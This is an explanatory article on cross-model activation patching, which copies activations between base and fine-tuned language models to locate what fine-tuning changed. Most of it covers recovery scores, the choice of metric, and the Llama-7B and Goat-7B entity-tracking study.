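# Cross-model activation patching: finding what fine-tuning changes inside a language model

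## Fine-tuning and the inside of a language model

Fine-tuning means taking a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text and training it further on a much smaller dataset, chosen for a purpose such as following instructions, doing arithmetic or not swearing. The model before this step is called the base model, and the model after it is called the fine-tuned model. Anyone can see that the two behave differently by typing prompts into both, but it is harder to find out what changed inside the network. One method is cross-model activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal values from one version of the model into the other and measures the effect on the output.

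A model's outputs are not enough to show what fine-tuning changed inside it. For example, GPT-2 medium, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues the one-word prompt "Holy" with a swear word. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, fine-tuned it to avoid toxic text, and the new version continued with "cow". The training may have erased whatever produced the swear word, or it may have left all of that in place and changed something else that keeps it from activating. Either change could produce "cow". The swear word also fell from first to fourth in the ranking of likely next words, but this could happen whether the original mechanism was partly erased or was intact but inactive.

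Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built a cleaner version of the same problem in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They took a small network that counts how often one token occurs in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different token. They could arrange the fine-tuning strings so that the two counts always differed by the same constant. A network can then get every string right either by learning the new count or by adding the constant to the old one. Strings without this pattern would expose the shortcut, but the experimenters knew to test them only because they had planted the pattern themselves. With a model trained on the web, nobody knows in advance which shortcuts to test for. Partly for this reason, Jain and colleagues define a model as having a capability, over some range of inputs, if a simple linear readout from one of its layers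 gives the right answer, even where the final output does not.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining comes first and uses the most compute. It adjusts the network's weights, the numbers in its matrices, so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, including unpleasant ones. Jain and colleagues use "fine-tuning" only for further training on a smaller dataset with smaller steps, often one to three orders of magnitude smaller than in pretraining.

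Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the training text is now a set of prompts paired with the responses the developer wants.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to human preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

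LoRA (low-rank adaptation) determines which numbers training may change, and a developer can combine it with SFT or preference training. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, so that the network computes with $W + BA$. For a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the addition has 40,960 trainable numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in the original. LoRA restricts the form of the change to each matrix, but this does not by itself guarantee that the network's behaviour will change only slightly.

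### The parts of a transformer

Weights stay the same once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights while it processes an input, and they differ from one input to the next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most of their activations are in or around a structure called the residual stream.

The residual stream is a running vector, one for each token position. It starts as a vector that stands for the token and its place in the text. Each layer then adds something to it, usually in two steps, an attention step and a feed-forward step:

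$$x^{\text{next}} = x + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

In GPT-2 medium, the vector has 1,024 entries and passes through 24 layers. After the last layer, the network compares it with a vector for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. So if fine-tuning changes layer 3, the activations at layer 20 will usually differ from the original model's too, even if layer 20's weights are unchanged.

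Attention heads move information between positions. Each head reads the residual stream and computes a query vector at the current position, and key and value vectors at that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and each key determines how much weight that key's position gets. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues point out that queries and keys determine where a head copies from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it copies. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up.

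In these models, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows. Software therefore stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache is also a bottleneck, because once the network has processed a prompt, later positions can access the prompt only through the cached keys and values. If two models process the prompt differently, the difference can reach later positions only through the cache or the tokens already generated.

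The feed-forward step, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It consists of a large number of neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT-2 medium, and each neuron has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. (They share a name with the keys and values of attention and nothing else.) With bias terms left out, the output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

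The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the incoming vector matches the neuron's key. The function $\sigma$ turns the match into an activation $m_i$, in its simplest version by setting negative numbers to zero. The layer then adds up the value vectors, each scaled by its activation.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied what the keys respond to. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most strongly, and asked graduate students to find patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, a neuron in layer 13 fired on text that ends partway through a range of times. This evidence covers only the strongest activations, and a typical input activates hundreds of neurons in a layer at once.

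*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a neuron with value vector $v_i$ shifts the score of a token $w$ by $m_i (e_w \cdot v_i)$, where $m_i$ is the neuron's activation and $e_w$ is the token's vector. Because $e_w \cdot v_i$ does not depend on the input, one can list the tokens that a neuron promotes without running the model. One list in GPT-2 begins with "drinks", "coffee" and "tea". Most lists are less coherent. Annotators could connect 37% of the top tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from the same formula, with the bias terms restored.

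The formula also shows three ways fine-tuning can change a neuron's contribution. It can change $v_i$, so that the neuron adds something different when it fires. It can change $k_i$, so that the neuron fires on different inputs. Or it can leave both unchanged and shift $x$, through changes in earlier layers, until $x$ matches $k_i$ too weakly for the neuron to fire. Comparing the neuron's weights before and after fine-tuning would not reveal this third kind of change.

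### Circuits

Heads and neurons seldom perform a task alone. A circuit is a small set of components, together with the connections between them, that accounts for most of a model's performance on one task. In the standard example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer here is "Mary", and the model scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time on such sentences.

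Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal at the end of the sentence to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name into the output. The circuit includes 1.1% of the model's head-and-position pairs, counting each head only at the positions where it matters.

They also proposed three criteria for a circuit. It should do the task about as well as the whole model (faithfulness), include everything the model uses for the task (completeness) and contain nothing unused (minimality). Their own circuit failed the hardest of these tests. Completeness is difficult partly because the model has backup heads, which copy the name only when the researchers disable the heads that normally do so. Switching off a component can therefore activate others that were idle, so a researcher who concludes that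 the component was unimportant may be wrong.

### Activation patching within one model

To find the components that matter for a task, researchers often use activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of one model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
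2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved in the clean run.

If the third run gives "Paris" and the second did not, the overwritten component carries information needed for the answer. Repeating the third run for each component shows which ones carry such information. The usual score is based on the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". It measures how far the patch moved this difference from its corrupted value towards its clean one, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration.

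The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that asks how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their recovery. Mediation analysis separates the drug's own effect on recovery from the effect of the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate steps. The method suits networks better than patients because a researcher can run the same network on the same sentence as often as needed, but can't both treat and not treat the same patient.

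They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their example model assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1, and this change is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect through one component, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that component to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". They ran a similar analysis of attention heads on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and in GPT-2 small, intervening on just 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

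Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the approach to look for facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single residual-stream vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs, so Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers play a large part in recalling facts.

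How sharp that picture looks depends on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap of one name for another. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur on ordinary text. A patching score is always relative to the contrast the experimenter chose, and within one model that contrast has to come from the input. A base model and its fine-tuned version provide another contrast, since both can be run on the same text.

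### What fine-tuning might do

Researchers have given three main accounts of what fine-tuning changes, and more than one could be true of the same model.

- **Strengthened:** fine-tuning improves mechanisms that the base model already has, so that the same components do the same job better.
- **Bypassed:** fine-tuning stops inputs from triggering an unwanted capability, while the weights that implement the capability stay largely intact.
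- **Built or rewired:** fine-tuning creates new computation or connects existing components in new ways, so that the fine-tuned model does the task by a route that the base model did not have.

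## How activations are swapped between two models

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same layers, heads and neurons, so every activation in one has a counterpart in the other. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave cross-model activation patching its name, in a study of how models keep track of which object is in which box. The model that supplies the activations is the donor, and the model that receives them is the recipient. An experiment has five steps:

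1. Run the donor on a prompt and save the activations of interest.
2. Run the recipient on the same prompt, token for token, and record its output.
3. Run the recipient again, but overwrite the chosen activations with the donor's.
4. Let the later layers run as usual, with the recipient's own weights.
5. Compare the result with the normal output of each model.

A swap at layer 13 doesn't affect the earlier layers, which have already run. The later layers compute with the donor's activation in place of the recipient's own. If the recipient's output moves towards the donor's, the copied activation carried part of the difference between the models in a form the recipient's later layers could use.

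Ordinary patching, as in the Eiffel Tower example, keeps the weights fixed and varies the prompt. Cross-model patching does the reverse. With $a_c$ for the activation of component $c$, $x$ for the input and $\theta$ for the weights, the two replacements are

$$\text{one model:}\quad a_c(x_{\text{corrupted}};\theta) \;\leftarrow\; a_c(x_{\text{clean}};\theta)$$

$$\text{two models:}\quad a_c(x;\theta_{\text{recipient}}) \;\leftarrow\; a_c(x;\theta_{\text{donor}})$$

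With one model, the experimenter can choose a very specific contrast between prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre in a prompt finds the components that handle the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian finds those that handle the language. With two models, the contrast is whatever training changed, which may include tone, format and knowledge at once. The experimenter can only choose prompts on which the change of interest is likely to outweigh the others.

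Some differences are hard to produce by editing a prompt. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that no pair of prompts captures the difference between a model with safety training and one without it, so they compare the two models directly. In both prompt-based and cross-model patching, a component that behaves identically in the two runs scores zero, even if the task depends on it. Cross-model patching therefore finds only the components that behave differently between the models, which may be far fewer than the task uses.

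The two models also need identical input. Developers usually wrap a chat model's prompts in a template that marks whose turn it is. If only the fine-tuned model gets the template, the token positions no longer line up, and differences between the models could come from the formatting as well as the training. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked base and fine-tuned models whether people or AI systems had written certain German texts. He gave both models in each pair the same plain prompt to isolate the effect of training.

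A copied activation also has to mean roughly the same thing in both networks. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, which makes this plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Prakash and colleagues found it interesting that their activations transferred, since fine-tuning could have moved the information into different directions. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk with a training method that only rescales neuron activations and leaves the neurons' key and value vectors unchanged. Models of different sizes have activation vectors with different numbers of dimensions. *Patchscopes* (2024) handles this with an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, between models of the same family. The top-ranked token was correct in up to 70% of cases for the Vicuna models and 80% for the Pythia models.

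### The recovery score

The usual way to report a patch is as a share of the gap between the two models:

$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{recipient}}{\text{donor} - \text{recipient}}$$

Each term is the same measurement, such as accuracy or a logit difference, taken on a different run. As in single-model patching, a ratio of 0 means the patch has no effect and 1 means it closes the whole gap. For example, *Test, then Route* (2026) uses the same ratio for two prompts within one model.

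$R$ can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Laubrock notes that this means the hybrid scores outside the range of the two original models. $R$ is unreliable when the models barely differ, because dividing by a small difference magnifies noise.

$R$ measures a share of the gap between the two models, so a patch that does nothing always scores zero, which isn't true of a share of the donor's performance. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying 16 directions of the residual stream from a fine-tuned model into its base recovered about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. But the base model already had 36.3% accuracy on the task, so a patch that did nothing would also have "recovered" a good part of that performance.

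### An example: rephrasing adjectives

A forum post about Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, provides an example small enough to follow by hand. Its findings are tentative because it is an informal exercise by someone new to the field. The prompt asks for new adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog" and starts the answer with "The", so "swift" is a good next word and "quick" is a bad one. The metric is the logit of "swift" minus the logit of "quick". It averages −1.02 in the base model and 7.37 in the instruct version, a gap of 8.39.

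The author copied the output of one head at a time from the instruct model into the base model. The best was L30H31, which means head 31 in layer 30, counting from zero. It scored 0.2, so the patched base model had a logit difference of

$$-1.02 + 0.2 \times 8.39 \approx 0.66$$

The base model now slightly preferred "swift". After "The", this head puts 37% of its attention on "quick" in the base model and 85% in the instruct model, and it lowers the logit of "quick". The next five heads scored much lower, two at 0.06 and three at 0.04.

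The six scores add up to 0.44, but this sum may count some effects twice, so it doesn't show that the six heads account for 44% of the change. Some of these heads are in layer 13, and their outputs can affect L30H31 seventeen layers later. Patching a layer-13 head includes any effect it has through L30H31. Patching L30H31 can include that effect again, because the donor computed this activation using its own layer 13.

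The sum can also be too low if two components work only in combination. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects, depending on how many layers they included. The joint score of the six Llama heads could therefore be above or below 0.44. Patching all six at once would show which, but the author tried no combinations.

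The post also measures L30H31's direct contribution to the logit difference, which is 2.13 in the base model and 5.7 in the instruct model. The gap of 3.57 is about twice the 1.68 effect of the patch. The two figures can differ because, in the patched run, the head's output still passes through the base model's last layers and final normalisation, which can weaken it.

### Accuracy, probability and logit difference

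The choice of measure can change which components look important. If the averages above came from a single prompt, patching L13H23, which scored 0.06, would move the logit difference from −1.02 to about −0.52, and "quick" would still have the higher logit. Patching L30H31 would move the difference past zero, so "swift" would have the higher logit. Accuracy would therefore give the two heads recovery scores of 0 and 1, although each patch would narrow the gap in logit difference and neither would come close to closing it. Averaging over many prompts reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy reasonable for confirming a circuit that researchers have already identified, but poor for finding one.

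Probability is continuous, but the same change in the logits can change it by very different amounts. If only two words are possible, raising the logit difference from −6 to −4 raises the better word's probability from 0.2% to 1.8%, while raising it from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 27% to 73%. A component can therefore look important just because the model already gave the two words similar probabilities.

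Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda tested this on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where two heads are known to work against the right name. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to pass their detection threshold. Logit difference detected both heads. The same problem should arise when patching between models if the base model gives the fine-tuned model's answer almost no probability, which is common when the behaviour is new.

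Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when different measures give different results. Its main weakness is that a patch can score well by damaging the model. In the rephrasing example, a patch that erased any preference between the two words would move the logit difference from −1.02 to 0. Its recovery score would be 0.12, twice that of L13H23, even though it added nothing to the base model's ability to rephrase. Looking at the two logits separately helps to catch such cases. *Test, then Route* also guards against them by counting an answer as flipped only if the two candidate answers together still have at least 30% of the probability.

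### The two directions

Copying activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether they are sufficient to produce the new behaviour in an otherwise unmodified base model. Copying in the other direction tests whether the fine-tuned model's own activations are necessary for that behaviour. For this second test, the donor and recipient swap places in the formula, so $R = 1$ means that the patched fine-tuned model behaves like the base model.

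Heimersheim and Nanda use a simple example to show why the two tests can give different results. In a version adapted to two models, fine-tuning changes attention heads A and B, and the new behaviour appears only when both have their new outputs. Copying A's new output into the base model does not produce the behaviour, because B still has its old output. Copying A's old output into the fine-tuned model removes the behaviour, so only this second test reveals that A matters.

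If either head is enough, copying the fine-tuned A into the base model produces the behaviour, but copying the old A into the fine-tuned model changes nothing, because B still produces the behaviour. This time only the first experiment reveals A's role. Backup heads cause a milder version of this problem. In a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect when researchers disabled a component.

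Patching in both directions is more informative than patching in only one. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) test, for each behaviour they study, whether the fine-tuned model's cache is enough to produce the behaviour in the base model and whether the fine-tuned model loses the behaviour when it uses the base model's cache.

### What to swap

Researchers can swap anything from a single number to the network's entire state at one layer, and what they swap determines what they can find.

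| Activation | What a swap can locate |
|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer and position | The depth and the token at which the difference is present |
| Attention head output | A step that moves information between tokens |
| MLP neuron activations | The neurons whose different firing matters |
| A few directions in the residual stream | How much of the difference fits into a small subspace |
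| KV cache of earlier tokens | Whether the difference comes from processing the earlier text |

The residual stream is a sensible place to start, because at each position it contains everything that the earlier layers have added. Laubrock divided each prompt into parts, such as the text to judge and the question after it, and swapped the residual stream over one part at a time. He repeated this at twelve layers to map the effect by layer and position. But the map does not identify which head or MLP wrote the information. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest moving to smaller components once the coarse search has narrowed down the location. The last step is path patching, where only one chosen later component receives the swapped value and everything else receives the original.

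In the rephrasing post, the author also copied value vectors, which determine what information a head moves, without copying where the head attends. For heads 20 to 23 of layer 13, this scored about 0.1, higher than copying any one head's output. The author took this as a sign that the base model's attention pattern suits the task better in these heads. A simpler explanation is that the value patch changes all four heads at once, because they share one set of values in this architecture, while each output patch changes only one.

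Swapping a neuron replaces its activation $m_i$, but the recipient model still multiplies that activation by its own value vector $v_i$. If fine-tuning changed $v_i$ but not $m_i$, the swap has no effect, whereas swapping the whole MLP output would transfer the change. There are too many neurons to test every group, so Chen and colleagues rank them by how much their activations differ between the two models on the same text, then patch progressively larger groups from the top of the list.

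The effect of a swap also depends on which directions researchers choose. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, swapping a small set of directions along which the two models' activations differed raised the base model's accuracy from 36.3% to 73.0%. Swapping coordinates from a Fourier analysis raised it only to 37.3%.

Swapping the KV cache separates processing the prompt from writing the answer, which other swaps often mix. The donor processes the prompt, and the recipient writes the answer while attending to the donor's keys and values. Loos and Eberle vary how much of the cache comes from the donor: every prompt token except the last, the whole prompt, or the whole prompt and the answer. The last prompt token needs special treatment because it adds an entry to the cache and its output also determines the first word of the answer. When the whole prompt comes from the donor, they run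 both models on this token, taking the cache entry from the donor and the first word from the recipient.

### Patching long answers

A single patched run is enough for a one-word answer. A model generates a longer answer one token at a time, and each new token adds a position that did not exist when the donor first ran. A patch on the prompt can still influence the activations at these positions through the cache, but the recipient computes them itself.

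The researcher can't reuse activations saved from an answer the donor wrote earlier, because the patched recipient may choose a different word early on, and the saved activations would then belong to a different text. Chen and colleagues solve this with what they call dynamic activation patching. They run the donor on the text so far and save the chosen neurons' activations. Then they run the recipient on the same text with those activations in place and add its next token to the text. They repeat both steps for each token until the answer ends. Loos and Eberle also run both models for every token when the donor supplies the cache for the answer as well as the prompt.

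Long answers are also harder to score, because there is no single correct next token. Chen and colleagues use a separate model to rate how safe the whole answer is. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts a direction associated with following an instruction and measures how closely the patched model's residual stream points along it. The recovery formula works with either measure, but a high score on the second does not guarantee a better answer.

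### Swapping weights or layers

Swapping activations copies the result of the donor's computation into the recipient, while swapping weights applies the donor's weights to the recipient's own activations. For a single neuron, an activation swap inserts the donor's $\sigma(x_{\text{donor}} \cdot k_{\text{donor}})$, and swapping its key vector gives $\sigma(x_{\text{recipient}} \cdot k_{\text{donor}})$. If fine-tuning changed only the earlier layers, the activation swap can have a large effect, but the key swap has none. Sun and colleagues swap the weights of individual heads and neurons, and *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) can also switch a component to its fine-tuned weights at some tokens and back at others. Model stitching takes the first $\ell$ layers from one model and the rest from the other. Laubrock points out that stitching without an adapter is a special case of activation patching,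 equivalent to swapping the full residual stream after layer $\ell$ at every position. Stitching can show that replacing the late layers is enough to change the output, but the new layers may depend on the activations they normally receive from the fine-tuned early layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) therefore recommends testing late layers on top of both the base model's early layers and the fine-tuned model's.

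## The case that fine-tuning strengthens mechanisms already present

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching in a study of why fine-tuning a language model on arithmetic also made it better at an unrelated task, tracking which object is in which box. They compared Llama-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, with Goat-7B, a version fine-tuned on arithmetic problems. The fine-tuning might have given Goat a new mechanism for tracking objects, or it might have improved the one Llama already had. They concluded that Goat uses an improved form of Llama's mechanism. Their evidence supports this if "mechanism" means the steps of the computation, but supports it less well if it means the same set of attention heads.

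### Tracking objects in boxes

Each test item lists seven boxes, each with a random letter and an object, and ends with an unfinished sentence about one of them. A shortened item might put an apple in Box F, a computer in Box Q and a document in Box X, then end with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple". A random guess among the seven objects is right 14% of the time.

Prakash and colleagues adapted a dataset by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster, changing the word order so that the object comes before the box in the list and after it in the question. If the list and the question both had the form "Box F contains the apple", a model could find the earlier text that matches the question and copy the next word, without keeping track of which object is in which box.

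"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" compares the base model Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared online, and Goat-7B was fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA. The researchers trained FLoat-7B themselves on Goat's data without LoRA, to check that their results did not depend on LoRA. Over 500 items, Llama scored 0.66 and Vicuna 0.67, while Goat and FLoat both scored 0.82.

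### The circuit in Llama-7B

Before comparing models, they had to find out how Llama does the task. They used path patching, which alters one connection at a time. For each prompt they wrote a second one with different objects, labels and question, and copied activations from the second run into the first. If a connection matters, the probability of the right object falls, and its score is

$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

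For example, a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 gives a score of −0.25. The researchers started at the output and collected the heads with the most negative scores for their direct effect on it. Then they looked for the heads that most affected those heads, and continued backwards through the network until they had four groups.

| Group | Heads | Token where it works | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The label in the list ("F" in "the apple is in Box F") | Collect information from that part of the list |
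| Position detectors | 20 | The label in the question ("F" in "Box F contains the") | Detect where in the list the right object is |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The last token ("the") | Bring this position to the last token |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last token ("the") | Attend to the object and copy it to the output |

In the example, structure readers gather information at the "F" in the list. Position detectors at the "F" in the question read this information, and position transmitters carry the result to the final "the". The transmitters' output then changes the queries of the value fetchers, so the fetchers attend to "apple" rather than "computer".

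In a separate experiment consistent with this account, Prakash and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to particular earlier tokens. Performance fell when they blocked attention either to the label in the question, in the early layers, or to the correct object, in the later layers. Blocking attention to a randomly chosen token did no harm.

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't give a cut-off, so the researchers took the top 90 and dropped those that added less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy, which left 72. A few heads are counted more than once because they work at more than one token. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average over many prompts and left all the MLPs running. The circuit scored 0.66, as high as the whole model, while random circuits of the same size scored zero.

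Llama has heads outside the circuit that can do some of the same work. With the value fetchers disabled, the whole model still scored 0.19, but the circuit alone scored 0. With the position transmitters disabled, the whole model scored 0.23 and the circuit scored 0.02. The whole model's extra accuracy may come from backup heads or from heads that the search missed.

### What the heads carry

Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking (DCM) to find out what information each group of heads passes on. A desideratum is a prediction that if the heads carry a certain kind of information, copying their activations from another prompt should change the answer to a particular word.

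For example, the original prompt might put a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and ask about Box X. The other prompt might put a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and ask about Box C, the third in its list. Heads that carry the object itself should make the model answer "computer", a word that does not occur in the original prompt. Heads that carry the position should make it answer "cross", the third object in the original list. A similar pair of prompts tests for heads that carry the box label.

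DCM then searches for the heads that fit a prediction. It gives each head in a group an adjustable switch and uses gradient descent to set the switches to make the predicted word as likely as possible, with a penalty for each head copied. Because DCM adjusts all the switches together, it can find heads that work only in combination.

All 40 value fetchers carry the object. Five of the seven position transmitters and 14 of the 20 position detectors carry its position. The structure readers matched none of the three predictions and are named only for attending mostly to their own part of the list. So Llama appears to look up an object mainly by its place in the list.

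The meaning of "place" is less clear here. Prakash and colleagues varied the second prompt and checked whether the transmitters' activations still pointed to the predicted object. They did so 38% of the time when the list had no commas, 35% when the text had extra words at the start, and 16% when the relevant box had the reverse order, as in "Box C contains the disk". Most answers therefore remain unexplained in all three cases. The researchers suspect that the model counts pairs of objects and boxes from the start of the text.

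They reran the main tests on the same heads in the three fine-tuned models, and each group carried the same kind of information as in Llama. The value fetchers were better than Llama's at retrieving the right object in all three models, with a 20% improvement in Goat. The position heads performed about as well in Vicuna and Goat as in Llama, and better in FLoat.

### How much of the gain the old circuit explains

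If fine-tuning only improved Llama's circuit, the same 72 heads should also be enough in Goat and FLoat. To test this, Prakash and colleagues disabled all the other heads in each model and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Whole model | Llama's 72 heads only | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
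| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The shares in the last column are high partly because Llama could already do most of the task. To see how much of the *improvement* the old circuit accounts for, Llama's own score has to be the starting point. For Goat, this gives

$$\frac{0.73 - 0.66}{0.82 - 0.66} = \frac{0.07}{0.16} \approx 0.44$$

and for FLoat 0.06 out of 0.16, or about 0.38. These are rough figures, since an accuracy measured on 500 items has a standard error of about 0.02. They may also flatter the old heads, because the test left the fine-tuned model's MLPs running, and some of the 0.07 could come from them. Vicuna adds little here. It is no better at the task than Llama, so there is no gain to explain, and its result shows only that training on conversations left the circuit in working order.

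The other 0.09 of Goat's gain depends on heads outside Llama's circuit. Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in Goat itself and found a circuit of 175 heads that scored 0.81. They describe it as roughly a superset of Llama's and conclude that fine-tuning added components. Of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit, 54 are in the same group in Goat's. Of the other 18, 13 are value fetchers in Llama, and five of these are listed as position transmitters in Goat. Fine-tuning might have changed their role, but four of the five are still value fetchers in FLoat, which had the same training data, so the sorting into groups may simply be noisy.

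The difference in size is also hard to interpret. Before pruning, the search in Llama started from 90 heads and the searches in Goat and FLoat started from 200, so part of the difference could come from these different starting points.

Prakash and colleagues report a more informative result in their appendix. They ran the original Llama, with no fine-tuned weights, keeping only Goat's 175 heads active. It scored 0.77, which is 0.11 higher than it scores with either its own 72 heads or all of its heads. The gain over Llama's own 72 heads suggests that heads that look like additions in Goat could already help with the task in Llama. The gain over the full model means that some of Llama's other heads must lower its score, and Prakash and colleagues suspect that these work against the right answer. Fine-tuning could have achieved much of its gain by making such heads interfere less. But the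 effect depends on which heads stay active, since Llama scored only 0.69 with FLoat's circuit, which also has 175 heads.

These findings fit the idea that the base model already had the components and that fine-tuning improved how it uses them. They fit less well with the idea that a fixed circuit of 72 heads simply became more accurate. A list of heads can't show whether fine-tuning changed the connections between them, but there is separate evidence on that question.

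### Patching the arithmetic models into Llama

For the last step, cross-model patching, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat into Llama, then repeated this with FLoat as the donor. For the three groups with a known function, they copied only the outputs of heads that DCM had linked to that function, such as 56 of Goat's 68 value fetchers. They copied the outputs of all the structure readers because they didn't know their function.

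Copying either of two groups raised Llama's accuracy above its usual 0.66. The value fetchers alone brought it up to the accuracy of Goat or FLoat, a recovery score of about 1, and the position transmitters gave a smaller but still substantial gain.

The full recovery is the more striking number, but it is weaker evidence of where the improvement is. The value fetchers are the last step of the circuit, and Goat computed their outputs using its own earlier layers. By that point, its answer was largely determined. Copying those outputs would help Llama whether Goat's value fetchers had improved or had just received a better position signal. Also, at most 27 of the 56 heads are value fetchers in Llama's own circuit, so the patch can't show that the old heads alone would have been enough. The researchers think the gain comes from both additional heads and better encoding in the shared ones.

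Patching the position transmitters from Goat into Llama leaves the final step to Llama's own value fetchers. They receive Goat's signal about where to attend and find the right object more often. This would be surprising if Goat tracked objects in some unrelated way, because Llama's heads could not then use the signal. The result is the study's best evidence that the two models share a mechanism, and it also shows that part of the improvement occurs before the final step.

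The study covers one task and three fine-tuned models, all small by current standards. Prakash and colleagues say it will take more tasks and models to find out whether the result is typical.

### Wrappers around old capabilities

Researchers had to infer the original mechanism in Llama-7B. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose abilities they had chosen. Their evidence comes from deleting neurons, training linear readouts and training the fine-tuned models further, not from copying activations between models.

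The simplest models in the study come from Tracr, a library that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One is the counting network from the introduction, which counts "a" in a string and which fine-tuning was meant to teach to count "b". One model was fine-tuned on strings in which the two counts always differed by the same constant. It got 98.3% of answers right on new strings with this pattern and 0.2% on strings without it. The model still attended to "a", as the original did, and adjusted the result. When no training string had the pattern, the same procedure produced a model that was 98.8% accurate on strings without the pattern and had started to attend to "b" as well.

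Jain and colleagues call the cheap adjustment a wrapper. If $f$ is the old capability, the fine-tuned model computes

$$g(f(x))$$

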